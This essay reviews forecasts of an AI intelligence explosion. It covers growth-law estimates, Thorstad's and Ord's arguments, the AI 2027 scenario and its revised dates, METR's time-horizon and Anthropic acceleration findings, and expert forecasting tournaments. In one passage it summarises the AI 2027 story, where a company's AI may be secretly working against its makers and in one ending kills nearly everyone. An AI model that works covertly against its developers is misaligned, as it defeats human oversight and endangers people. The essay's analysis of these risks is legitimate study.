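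Training data could also run short. The supply of text on the internet is on course to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the present rate of progress. In mathematics and coding, developers have reduced their reliance on such text by letting models learn from the success or failure of their own attempts. The same method suits AI research because an AI can make a change, test it and see the result quickly. Biology depends on slower and more expensive experiments, so an intelligence explosion might produce AI systems that excel at AI research long before it produced systems equally good at biology.

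Some research tasks may be hard to automate and could become bottlenecks. In a theoretical model that includes both hardware and software, Davidson and others found that sufficiently fast automation could overcome these bottlenecks. But the evidence on such tasks is indirect, and nobody has good data on which ones will remain or how much they would slow research.

Other steps take time. A leading model's training run can last three months or more, no matter who designed it. Developers could keep improving the same model instead of training a new one, or train more efficiently, but Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much either would help.

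### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

Much of this doubt predates the estimates of *r*. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, accepted for the sake of argument that machines may come close to human intelligence, but disputed the claim that their intelligence will then keep accelerating until it is orders of magnitude beyond ours. He considered this claim extraordinary enough to need very strong evidence, and gave four reasons to expect growth to slow: good ideas become harder to find, a single bottleneck can hold up the whole process, physical limits rule out one way of improving after another, and intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it.

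His main example of ideas becoming scarce is Moore's law. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of chipmakers' research fell eighteen-fold, and they kept Moore's law going by spending far more on research.

The chip example is weaker than it looks, because diminishing returns do not prevent an explosion as long as the research workforce grows faster than the difficulty. At one doubling every two years, transistor counts rose about three-million-fold over that period, while research effort had to rise only eighteen-fold to keep the pace steady. This gives an *r* of about 5, though the figure for labour alone would be lower because research spending includes equipment. If each generation of chips had supplied proportionally more researchers, as in Yudkowsky's story of designers who run on their own chips, growth would have exploded. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates suggest that the workforce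 would outgrow the difficulty in AI software too, though by a much smaller margin.

Thorstad used the same history to criticize Nick Bostrom's 2014 derivation of hyperbolic growth, which assumed that computing capacity doubled every eighteen months with roughly constant effort. Thorstad was right that the effort was far from constant. But if λ is 1, correcting the mistake lowers ε in the growth law only from 1 to about 0.8, which still gives a finite-time singularity. Thorstad concluded that Bostrom's model would not even produce exponential growth, but that conclusion also depends on his claim that intelligence lags far behind hardware.

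For that claim, he cited a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, in which exponential growth in computing power had brought only linear gains. The results for games, at least, depend on the choice of scale. Ord (2026) notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that an Elo rating, the usual measure of a chess player's strength, is the logarithm of a quantity that determines the odds of winning. A steady rise in Elo points is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of beating a given opponent.

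The growth law partly avoids this problem because *A* can measure efficiency instead of intelligence. Ord points out that such a model describes an efficiency explosion, in which AI researchers become more numerous. He treats it as something of a lower bound because AI could also work on becoming smarter. But even if the model is right, it doesn't establish that machines would become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, which is the claim Thorstad was attacking.

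Thorstad's argument about evidence was stronger. Chalmers had supported his case by comparing Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, with an average person, who did not. Thorstad replied that one moment early in the history of computing is no evidence of whether growth will last, and that people who believe in a singularity must show that it will. He cited the 1960 population formula as a warning.

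The estimates of *r* draw on far more data than the story about Turing, but they also describe the past. To reach the tenfold pace, *r* has to stay near 1.39 while software quality rises about 360-fold. A rise that large is not outlandish. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, estimates that AI algorithms became about three times as efficient each year for a decade, which compounds to almost 60,000-fold. But companies were also buying many more chips during that decade, and the stock of chips would hardly grow in an explosion driven by software alone.

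A tenfold acceleration therefore holds up fairly well against Thorstad's criticism, but growth over many further orders of magnitude has less support. In their reply to critics such as Thorstad, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson similarly separate a weak version of the singularity hypothesis from a strong one. They argue that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety.

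### Where the formula stops working

Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes *A* will become infinite. Modellers typically expect the formula to stop matching reality before *T*\*, and take the infinity as a sign that some process missing from the equation must take over by then. Chan and colleagues accept that *r* must eventually drop below 1, because computation has physical limits.

The usual guess is that *A* follows an S-curve, with growth slowing as it nears a ceiling. But a hyperbola rises so steeply that it might fit the data for only a few months and still correctly describe an enormous range of capabilities.

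The ceiling may be far below the limits of intelligence. In Ord's account, the best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may fall short of other designs. Training data may lack what an AI needs to learn some skills, however efficient the AI is. Genewein and colleagues agree that such growth typically bends into an S-curve well before the singularity, but add that nobody knows at what point frictions will start to slow it. Forecasters can't tell from early data where the ceiling is, which is also true of Modis's logistic curves.

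Ord's main contribution is to account for the time each round of improvement takes, which he calls the generation time. The growth law treats improvement as continuous, as if every gain helped with the next one immediately, but developers have to build or modify a system before it can help build its successor. If every round takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many rounds fit in before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so *A* cannot become infinite by that date, however large the improvements are.

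Growth could still be extremely fast. If software quality starts at 10 and squares every three months, it reaches 10¹⁶ after a year. There is no singularity, because quality is finite on every date.

A true singularity requires rounds of self-improvement to shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time. Ord considers this highly unlikely. Developers can rewrite the software tools around a model in seconds, but these tools are only a small part of what makes an AI better at research. Improving the main training process takes months, and designing a new way to manufacture chips can take decades.

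He therefore sketches an explosion in phases. At first AI improves exponentially at the pace that human researchers set. As AI takes over the research, the generation time falls and the growth rate climbs. Once the generation time cannot fall further, growth is exponential again but much faster, until AI approaches a ceiling and growth levels off. An observer would see faster-than-exponential growth only during the transition from human to machine speed. Someone who fitted a hyperbola to that period would predict a date for a singularity that would not happen.

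Rising growth rates are not enough to identify a singularity either. If AI improved by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next, 30 per cent the month after, and so on, its capability would grow faster than exponentially but never become infinite. Whether a singularity lies ahead depends on how fast AI would improve at every level of capability above the present one, which nobody can measure. Ord concludes that, without strong assumptions about the form of the equation, measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion. This supports Thorstad's complaint about local evidence, but also means that a slowdown would not prove the sceptics right.

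Faster AI research would be a cause for concern even without a singularity. If automation made the research ten times as fast and the pace then held steady, each year would bring a decade of progress at the earlier pace.

### Forecasting an explosion from inside

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews with 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025. A research scientist at a leading AI company viewed the singularity as "an event horizon" because they could not picture what it would be like to have built something that improves itself so quickly. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the companies' staff. The sample is small, and most of the 182 people invited did not take part.

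*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much an observer inside an explosion could predict if the growth law were true. In its version of the law, progress comes in separate improvements at random times. Each one multiplies *A* by 1 + *h* (*h* is 0.1 for a 10 per cent improvement). The average rate at which they arrive is proportional to *A*^ε, so each improvement shortens the average wait for the next. Randomness affects only the date of an explosion, which is certain if *r* is above 1 and otherwise never happens.

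Li and colleagues set ε to 0.39, following Chan and colleagues' central values. They chose the initial growth rate to match a steady doubling every 4.5 months. If each improvement is 10 per cent, this rate initially gives one improvement every 19 days on average. They say the results illustrate their theorems and are not forecasts of AI development.

| Size of each improvement | Average time to infinity (months) | 90% range (months) | Chance within a year |
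|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 | 15.5 to 17.9 | Practically zero |
| 10% | 17.0 | 13.4 to 21.0 | 0.7% |
| 100% (a doubling) | 19.0 | 9.7 to 31.9 | 14% |
| 900% (tenfold) | 25.2 | 6.9 to 57.0 | 20% |

The date is fairly predictable if progress consists of many small steps, because short and long waits average out, but it can vary by years if progress consists of a few breakthroughs. The seventeen months that Chan and colleagues calculated for a tenfold pace is roughly the average in this model when each improvement is a doubling, and the actual time could be much shorter or longer.

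The uncertainty in the forecast stays the same proportion of the time left as the date approaches. With improvements of 10 per cent and an average of 17 months to go, the 90 per cent range runs from about 21 per cent below the average to 24 per cent above it. With 5.6 months to go, the percentages are the same. Each improvement shortens all later waits in the same proportion, so the remaining process is a faster copy of the whole. The uncertainty shrinks when measured in days, but so does the time available to act on the forecast.

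This is a problem for anyone who needs a fixed amount of time to respond. Suppose that improvements come as doublings and a government needs twelve months to put a safeguard in place. To be 95 per cent sure of finishing before *T*\*, it has to start while the expected doubling time is still at least 5.6 months. In the illustration the doubling time starts at 4.5 months, so the government is already too late to be that sure.

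These ranges assume that the observer knows *r*. When Li and colleagues replaced the fixed value with a distribution that matches one of Ho and Whitfill's intervals, *r* had a 74 per cent chance of being above 1. If it was, the median time to the explosion was 17.3 months, with a 15 per cent chance of more than five years and a 7 per cent chance of more than ten. Although an explosion was certain in those cases, the average wait was infinite, and so useless as a forecast, because *r* could be so close to 1 that the explosion was almost arbitrarily far off.

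Li and colleagues also tested what happens if an improvement helps with research only after a fixed delay, such as the time it takes to deploy a new model. In their model, any such delay, however short, prevents *A* from ever becoming infinite, because the workforce during each delay depends only on software that already exists. This is a version of Ord's result about generation times.

With *r* at 1.39 and a delay of three months, the *logarithm* of software quality eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. At that rate, software 100 times as good as at the start becomes 10,000 times as good after 6.4 months and 100 million times as good after another 6.4 months. A forecaster who wants a date would do better to ask when software will reach a particular level of capability than when the curve reaches infinity.

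### When an observer could notice

Even if the date is uncertain, an observer might be able to detect that an explosion has begun. Li and colleagues imagined an observer who must choose between two possibilities. Either improvements arrive at a constant average rate, which means steady exponential progress, or the rate has risen with every improvement since the record began. The observer records *n* waiting times between improvements and then decides once.

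Each improvement adds ℓ = ε ln(1 + *h*) to the logarithm of the arrival rate. The first few waits are almost the same in both cases, and the difference builds up slowly. By the *k*-th improvement, the logarithms of the rates differ by *k*ℓ. The evidence depends on the sum of the squares of these differences, which is about ℓ²*n*³/3. For small improvements, the chance of a wrong decision falls to the tolerated level when ℓ²*n*³/12 = *z*², where *z* comes from the bell curve and equals 1.645 for an error of 5 per cent. Solving for *n* gives

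*n* ≈ (12*z*²)^(1/3) × ℓ^(−2/3)

For improvements of 10 per cent, ℓ is 0.39 × ln 1.1, or 0.0372. The first factor is then 3.19 and the second 8.98. Their product is 28.6, so the observer needs about 29 improvements. On average these take 11.2 of the expected 17.0 months.

The formula is an approximation. Li and colleagues' exact calculation gives 30 improvements, which take 11.4 months and leave 5.6 months. By then, software is about 17 times as good as at the start, and progress is three times as fast. An observer who assumed the original pace would have expected about 18 improvements in that time.

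| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Average months until the decision | Average months left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 | 10.1 |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 | 5.6 |
| 100% (a doubling) | 9 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| 900% (tenfold) | 5 | 24.9 | 0.3 |

If progress comes in doublings, the observer becomes confident when research is already about ten times as fast. If it comes in tenfold leaps, the observer becomes confident with about eight days left.

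Unlike a real observer, this one knows the original rate of progress exactly, knows how much each improvement would raise it, and sees every improvement as it happens. If the original rate is unknown, Li and colleagues suspect, but have not proved, that the test needs about 1.6 times as many improvements. For improvements of 10 per cent, that would be about 46, which would take roughly 14 of the 17 months. If the size of the acceleration is also unknown and could be arbitrarily small, no fixed number of observations can guarantee a reliable answer. The calculation also doesn't account for repeating the test after every improvement, which would add another chance of a false alarm each time.

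Real observers see model releases, papers and whatever figures companies choose to publish, not the improvements themselves. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI reported that its AI agents ran for 3.1 working days for every day one of its people worked. Li and colleagues point out that this figure is not an estimate of either *E* or *r*. People inside the companies may have better evidence, which the model leaves out, such as how much each round of research cost and how much it achieved. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making companies report such data.

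## AI 2027 and its authors' changing dates

The growth law shows how automated research might accelerate, but not when the automation begins. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario that gives dates for the start of automation and the acceleration that follows. It follows a fictional American company month by month. AI takes over the company's coding early in 2027 and then its research, and by the end of the year the company has a superintelligence. The story continues to 2030, well past the point where Vinge thought prediction would end.

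The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote an earlier scenario in 2021, a year-by-year account of AI up to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* called it a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the years that followed. That is a friendly verdict, since the blog's writer, Scott Alexander, also helped write *AI 2027*. OpenAI hired Kokotajlo a year after the first scenario, and he left in 2024 and founded the project that produced *AI 2027*. His co-author Eli Lifland is a superforecaster, someone with a proven record of accurate probability forecasts on short-run questions.

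### From long tasks to a superhuman coder

The scenario's main quantitative support comes from a measure devised by the evaluation group METR. METR gives an AI a set of software tasks and times skilled people on the same tasks. It then fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *b* is the steepness of the curve, and *h* is the AI's time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. Requiring a higher success rate gives a shorter horizon. If *b* is 1, the horizon for 80 per cent success is a quarter of *h*.

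In March 2025, METR put the best model's horizon at about an hour. The horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, but the most recent data showed it doubling about every four months. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* extended this trend to a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply.

Suppose a superhuman coder needs a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. Reaching that from one hour takes 7.4 doublings. If each doubling takes seven months, the superhuman coder arrives in the middle of 2029. If each takes four months, it arrives in the late summer of 2027. METR's data could support either doubling time, so the forecasters had to use their judgement to choose. They also had to judge how long a horizon a superhuman coder needs, whether the doublings would get shorter, and how much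 AI would speed up research along the way.

AI 2027 relied on judgement even more for the months after the superhuman coder arrives. It estimated how long each further step would take human researchers working alone, then divided by an assumed speed-up. It assumed that a superhuman coder would make algorithmic progress about five times as fast, and that an AI matching the best researchers would make it about 25 times as fast. A step that would take people four years would then take about ten months with the superhuman coder and two months with the AI researcher. Nobody could check these numbers in 2025, because no such systems existed.

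The rest of AI 2027 is a story. Late in 2027, a committee learns that the company's newest AI may be working against its makers and has to decide whether to slow down. In one ending, the race continues and the AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, the company switches to a design it can monitor, and people stay in charge. AI 2027 doesn't assign a probability to either ending. The endings diverge where the defensible version of Vinge's claim would put the limit on prediction. Once machines are far more capable than people, what happens next depends on their goals, which the authors didn't claim to know.

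The authors had reached their date by other means before they checked it by extrapolating METR's trend. They had nearly finished the scenario when METR published its graph, and Kokotajlo said that the graph had played no part in forming his views.

AI 2027's authors described its scenario as faster than their median forecasts but close to their modes. Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do nearly all intellectual work as well as people, had just moved from 2027 to 2028, and Lifland gave AGI only a 20 to 25 per cent chance of arriving by 2027. A forecaster can think 2027 is the most likely single year and still have a later median, because most of the probability is spread thinly over the following decades.

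### A curve that hardly needs data

In June 2025 a blogger who writes as titotal published a long critique of the timeline model. The critique focused mainly on one of the model's possible curves, in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10 per cent less time than the one before.

Such a curve has a finite-time singularity, as does Yudkowsky's story of the chip designers. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the infinitely many later doublings take another 40.5 months combined, for a total of 45 months wherever the curve starts. The table shows how long an AI would need to reach a horizon of one working month.

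| Horizon at the start | If every doubling takes 4.5 months | If each doubling is 10% shorter than the last |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 33 months | 24 months |
| One second | 86 months | 39 months |

Replacing the AI of 2025 with one that could only manage one-second tasks would delay the date forecast by the ordinary exponential by more than four years, but the date forecast by the bending curve by only 15 months. A forecast that claims to start from measured abilities should be much more sensitive to them. The bending curve's date depended mostly on the assumed 10 per cent and the length of the first doubling. titotal also objected that the bending curve fitted the earlier data poorly when traced backwards.

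Kokotajlo and Lifland had a reason to expect the trend to bend. An AI that can do every coding task has no finite time horizon, so if full automation ever comes, a plain exponential must fail before then. This argument is fair, but it doesn't show that the bend has begun or that 10 per cent is the right size for it.

In their reply, the two thanked titotal for finding a few mistakes, promised to fix most of them and paid a $500 bounty. They denied that the critique overturned their main conclusion, that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. Lifland had already changed his own forecast to somewhat later dates that May, after other feedback.

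Both sides were largely right. The model did not justify the precision of its charts, and titotal showed why. But "a serious possibility" is a modest conclusion that doesn't depend on faster-than-exponential growth. A constant four-month doubling time supports it if a month-long horizon is enough.

### Two-thirds of the expected pace

In December 2025 the project replaced its model. The new one put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one had. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) attributed much of the change to a much lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding.

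Two months later, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* put real progress at 58 to 66 per cent of the scenario's pace on its headline measure. The simplest way to apply that result is to lengthen the scenario's timeline in proportion. In the scenario, the takeoff from full coding automation to superintelligence began about 21 months after publication and ended after about 33. Dividing those figures by 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, which moves the takeoff to between late 2027 and mid-2029. The project also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, and allowing for that moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

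Their personal forecasts were later still. Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation was 2029, and he expected superintelligence about a year after that. Lifland's median was in the early 2030s, and he expected superintelligence to take about two more years.

The headline pace depends on the averaging method. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* reports that averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gives a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84, though its authors considered this a worse indicator. The categories also differed widely. The blog Second Thoughts pointed out that AI companies' revenue had reached 80 per cent of its predicted level, while "uplift", the amount by which AI speeds up the people who use it, had reached only 17 per cent. Uplift matters most for an intelligence explosion, so the two-thirds figure alone made the scenario look more accurate than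 it was.

The low uplift score is at least partly explained by a starting estimate that was too high. After the scenario came out, METR published a trial in which experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools than without them. The AI Futures Project replied to its critics that this had lowered its estimate of uplift at the starting point, early 2025, and that uplift had since risen to about the level it once thought had already been reached. If so, the project had overestimated the starting level more than the growth, though it had no reliable way to measure either.

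### The limits of time horizons

In April 2026 the dates began to move earlier instead of later. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) forecast when AI would reach a milestone called the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to AI Productivity.

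New data caused part of the change. METR had revised its measurements, recent models had stayed on the fast trend, and Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. But he also cut the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, at 80 per cent reliability, from three years to one, because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. At a steady four months per doubling, the second cut alone brings the date forward by about six months. It may have been sensible, but it was a change of opinion about what time horizons mean, which no measurement of them could have required.

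By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead were looking for a better method than extrapolating time horizons, which they wrote had "huge weaknesses" (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). They didn't know which horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon would, and people who disagreed about the bend in the curve got vastly different dates. They preferred to extrapolate coding uplift minus one, so that an AI with no effect counts as zero. An uplift of 2 then becomes 3 after one doubling, 5 after two and 9 after three.

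METR had also begun to run out of tasks long enough to measure the most capable AIs. Its longest tasks take people about 16 hours. When an AI completes nearly all the tasks in the set, the length at which it would succeed half the time is at or beyond the longest of them, so there is little data to constrain the fitted curve. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, was 14.5 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 6 to 98 hours. The top of that interval is about four doublings above the bottom, which is about 16 months of progress at four months per doubling.

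More long tasks would narrow the interval, but they wouldn't show which kind of task to count. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the horizon on software tasks with easily checked results at around 20 times the horizon on METR's set. On tasks picked at random from the internal work of AI companies, the horizon is a half to a third as long as on METR's set. The same AI's horizon can therefore differ 40-fold to 60-fold between the two kinds of task, a gap of almost two years on the fast trend.

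METR needs tasks that a computer can mark as passed or failed, and ordinary work is messier. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compared the forecasts with what OpenAI and Google have released about AI use inside their own companies. He found much shorter horizons inside the companies, and at OpenAI the 80 per cent horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than either the scenario or METR's trend implied. He concluded that the gap between benchmarks and real work is widening, whereas Redwood Research thinks it is roughly stable.

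The disagreement matters because a constant threefold gap delays everything by only about six months, whereas a widening gap means that the trend in real work is slower than the trend on the chart, and the delay keeps growing. Four months of data from one company is not much evidence for deciding between them. Naam also had little data from Anthropic, which has released less detail, although the most dramatic evidence of 2026 came from that company.

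### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

On 5 November 2026 METR published a study of Anthropic. Four METR researchers had spent eleven weeks at the company, where they could interview staff and see internal test scores and data on training. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

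The main published evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only one way of doing the analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that the lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

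The shape of the curve is uncertain too. In *dprkay's Shortform* on LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew the graph in several ways and found that a sudden jump with Anthropic's Mythos models, followed by a slope about 1.6 times the old one, also fit the data quite well. This fit still shows an acceleration, but a forecaster who treats a one-off jump as part of the slope will project it into every future year.

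METR then guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. It ruled out faster growth in computing power as a cause. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but would not explain why it lasted. The rest of the case is largely secret. The summary of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said the evidence could help other developers go faster.

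METR takes no payment for this work, though it does use free access to the companies' models. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR published a finding unfavourable to Anthropic, which had invited it in. METR found that the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that critics doubt whether an evaluator that relies on a company's cooperation can act as a check on it. For now, outsiders have to rely on the judgement of a careful group because they cannot repeat the analysis.

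Even a doubling in the pace of AI progress would require researchers' labour to become something like ten times as productive, according to an estimate in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. She reasons that progress comes from both better algorithms and more computing power, and only the algorithms had sped up, so they must improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of labour, so labour must become four to nine times as productive. Cotra raises the estimate to about tenfold because the easy ideas now run out sooner.

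Anthropic's staff reported about twelvefold in informal polls, and Cotra found the match surprisingly good. It is less reassuring because people are not very good at judging how AI affects their speed. In METR's earlier trial, programmers believed that AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

### Back to 2027

Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project moved its forecast back to its original year. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) interpreted the report as implying that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast, and placed this five months ahead of the scenario. Simple arithmetic gives a similar figure, since 80 per cent of an extra 0.9 is about 0.7, for a total of about 1.7.

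This time their milestone was the Superhuman AI Researcher, which a company has when it would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human team in the world without AI. All the authors now think it will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. In August, Kokotajlo had given it a 50 per cent chance before 2029, and Lifland's median had been about 2030. The authors give probabilities ranging from 35 to 65 per cent that AI will beat top human experts at virtually every task before 2028.

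They used several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
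| Use Tom Davidson's simple model of the feedback loop | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the project's existing model that show a 1.7-fold acceleration in November 2026 | February 2027 |

Much of the evidence comes from one company in one year, so the agreement is less impressive than it looks. If Anthropic's staff overestimate how much AI helps them, or if the company's index overstates the change in slope, several rows of the table would need to be revised together.

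The last row keeps only the runs that matched the acceleration seen by November. In August, the chance of an acceleration this large by then was less than 4 per cent even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, so this method discards at least 24 out of 25 runs. Those that remain are the most unusual, and they may match November for the wrong reason. When the authors also required a 1.2-fold acceleration in May, the predicted dates moved later. They looked for the cause of the model's error but did not reach a firm conclusion.

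The size of the error is also uncertain. If Anthropic's progress had sped up by a factor of 1.3, the bottom of METR's range, and AI's share of the speed-up were still 80 per cent, AI would account for a factor of only 1.24. At the top of the range, it would account for a factor of 2.6. The August model could therefore have been badly wrong or not wrong at all.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) was confident that full automation of AI research was closer than he had thought, but only moderately more inclined to expect an intelligence explosion afterwards. Many readers had drawn the two conclusions together. A doubling of the pace without a matching increase in computing power is evidence against the view that a shortage of experiments halts progress early, but the shortage could still limit progress later. Davidson's reading seems right, because METR measured the approach to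 full automation, and the returns to research effort after that point remain as uncertain as before.

### Do the revisions count against the forecasters?

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | AGI | Median 2028 | 20–25% by 2027 |
| Start of 2026 | Automated Coder | Median late 2029 | Median early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Median mid-2028 | Median mid-2030 |
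| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 50% before 2029 | Median about 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably 2027 | Median 2027 |

A lot of new evidence arrived in 2026, and a forecaster who never changed a date in response to evidence would be worse than one who moved it by years and then moved it back. Such large revisions don't necessarily show that the forecaster knows nothing about the date.

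A more exact test adds up the squares of a forecaster's revisions. Suppose someone gives an event a probability *p* and keeps revising it until the event happens or fails to. If every revision reflects only new evidence, nobody can predict the next revision from the earlier ones, and the squared revisions add up, on average, to *p*(1 − *p*). Starting from 20 per cent, that is 0.16. A forecaster who goes from 20 to 50 per cent, down to 10 and up to 60 already has a total of 0.09 + 0.16 + 0.25, or 0.50. One such total could be bad luck, but totals this far above the expected average over many questions would show that the forecaster was reacting to noise.

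Nobody can run this test on the table above because the milestone keeps changing. Each change had a reason, and the later definitions are better than the early ones. But an Automated Coder and a Superhuman AI Researcher are different milestones, so switching from one to the other hides some of the change in the forecast dates.

Forecasters can also make the opposite mistake and react too slowly, in which case successive revisions tend to go in the same direction. The blogger thezvi accused them of this in November, in *Quickly, There's No Time*. He thought many of the new dates were belated corrections, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the acceleration for months, though he still put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he noted that a document Anthropic released with Opus 5.5,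 six weeks before METR's report, had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5. The order of the revisions fits his complaint. Lifland or the project moved the dates later in May and December 2025, then earlier in April, August and November 2026, so the direction changed only once in five revisions. But five coin tosses show at most one such change about 31 per cent of the time, so this is weak evidence at best.

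The authors have changed their dates in response to evidence and explained each change in public, which few forecasters do. Their models deserve less trust. The first relied on a curve that made little use of its data. The second lowered its estimate of the speed-up from AI before full automation, and the actual speed-up then differed from that estimate. The authors' judgement that 2027 was a serious possibility predates both models and has stayed fairly stable.

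A record of forecasts that come due every few months could show whether the project's method is responding to evidence or failing. The project would fix its definitions, publish probabilities for the next quarter's uplift, index scores and automated share of research, and compare its accuracy with that of a simple extrapolation of the trend. If its 90 per cent ranges contained the actual result about nine times in ten and its forecasts beat the extrapolation, its longer-range dates would deserve more weight. The 4 per cent forecast from August is one entry in such a record, and a poor one if METR's central estimate is right.

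The 2027 date may never be tested. *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders* based the original forecast on the assumption of no catastrophe, no supply-chain disruption and no slowdown by governments or companies. The November forecast also assumes no deliberate slowdown, and its authors published it with a call for an industry-wide pause. If the companies agree to pause and the predicted advances don't arrive in 2027, that will not show that the forecast was wrong.

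## Expert panels and superforecasters scored on AI progress

The AI Futures Project is a small group whose members mostly agree about the near future. Larger groups with more varied opinions have also made probabilistic forecasts of AI progress, and enough of their questions have resolved to judge how accurate they were.

The most thorough test began in June 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is the psychologist Philip Tetlock, invited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts to its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), most superforecasters earn that title by finishing in the top 2 per cent for accuracy in one year of a geopolitical forecasting contest run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. Thirty-two of the experts worked on AI, and the others worked on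 nuclear weapons, biology, climate or long-run risks in general.

### Four months of argument

*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage tournament with 172 questions, some about the next few years and others about human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters and experts worked in separate groups before exchanging arguments with each other. Participants earned rewards for accurate forecasts and for written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

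The institute wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade each other. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI in the long run, and that neither group moved the other much. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of human extinction through AI by 2100 was 0.38 per cent.

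Ideal reasoners who share all their evidence should move closer to agreement. Karger and colleagues suggest that participants instead looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, and did so more freely on distant questions because they wouldn't be embarrassed by the results. As support, the researchers found that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried others were. Fatigue probably contributed too. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, and some participants later said that comment threads were a poor place to argue about such a complicated subject.

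### What they expected of AI

By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Four of them were about AI's results on tests. The table shows the probabilities forecasters gave to the actual outcomes, from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Test | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
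|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exam) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

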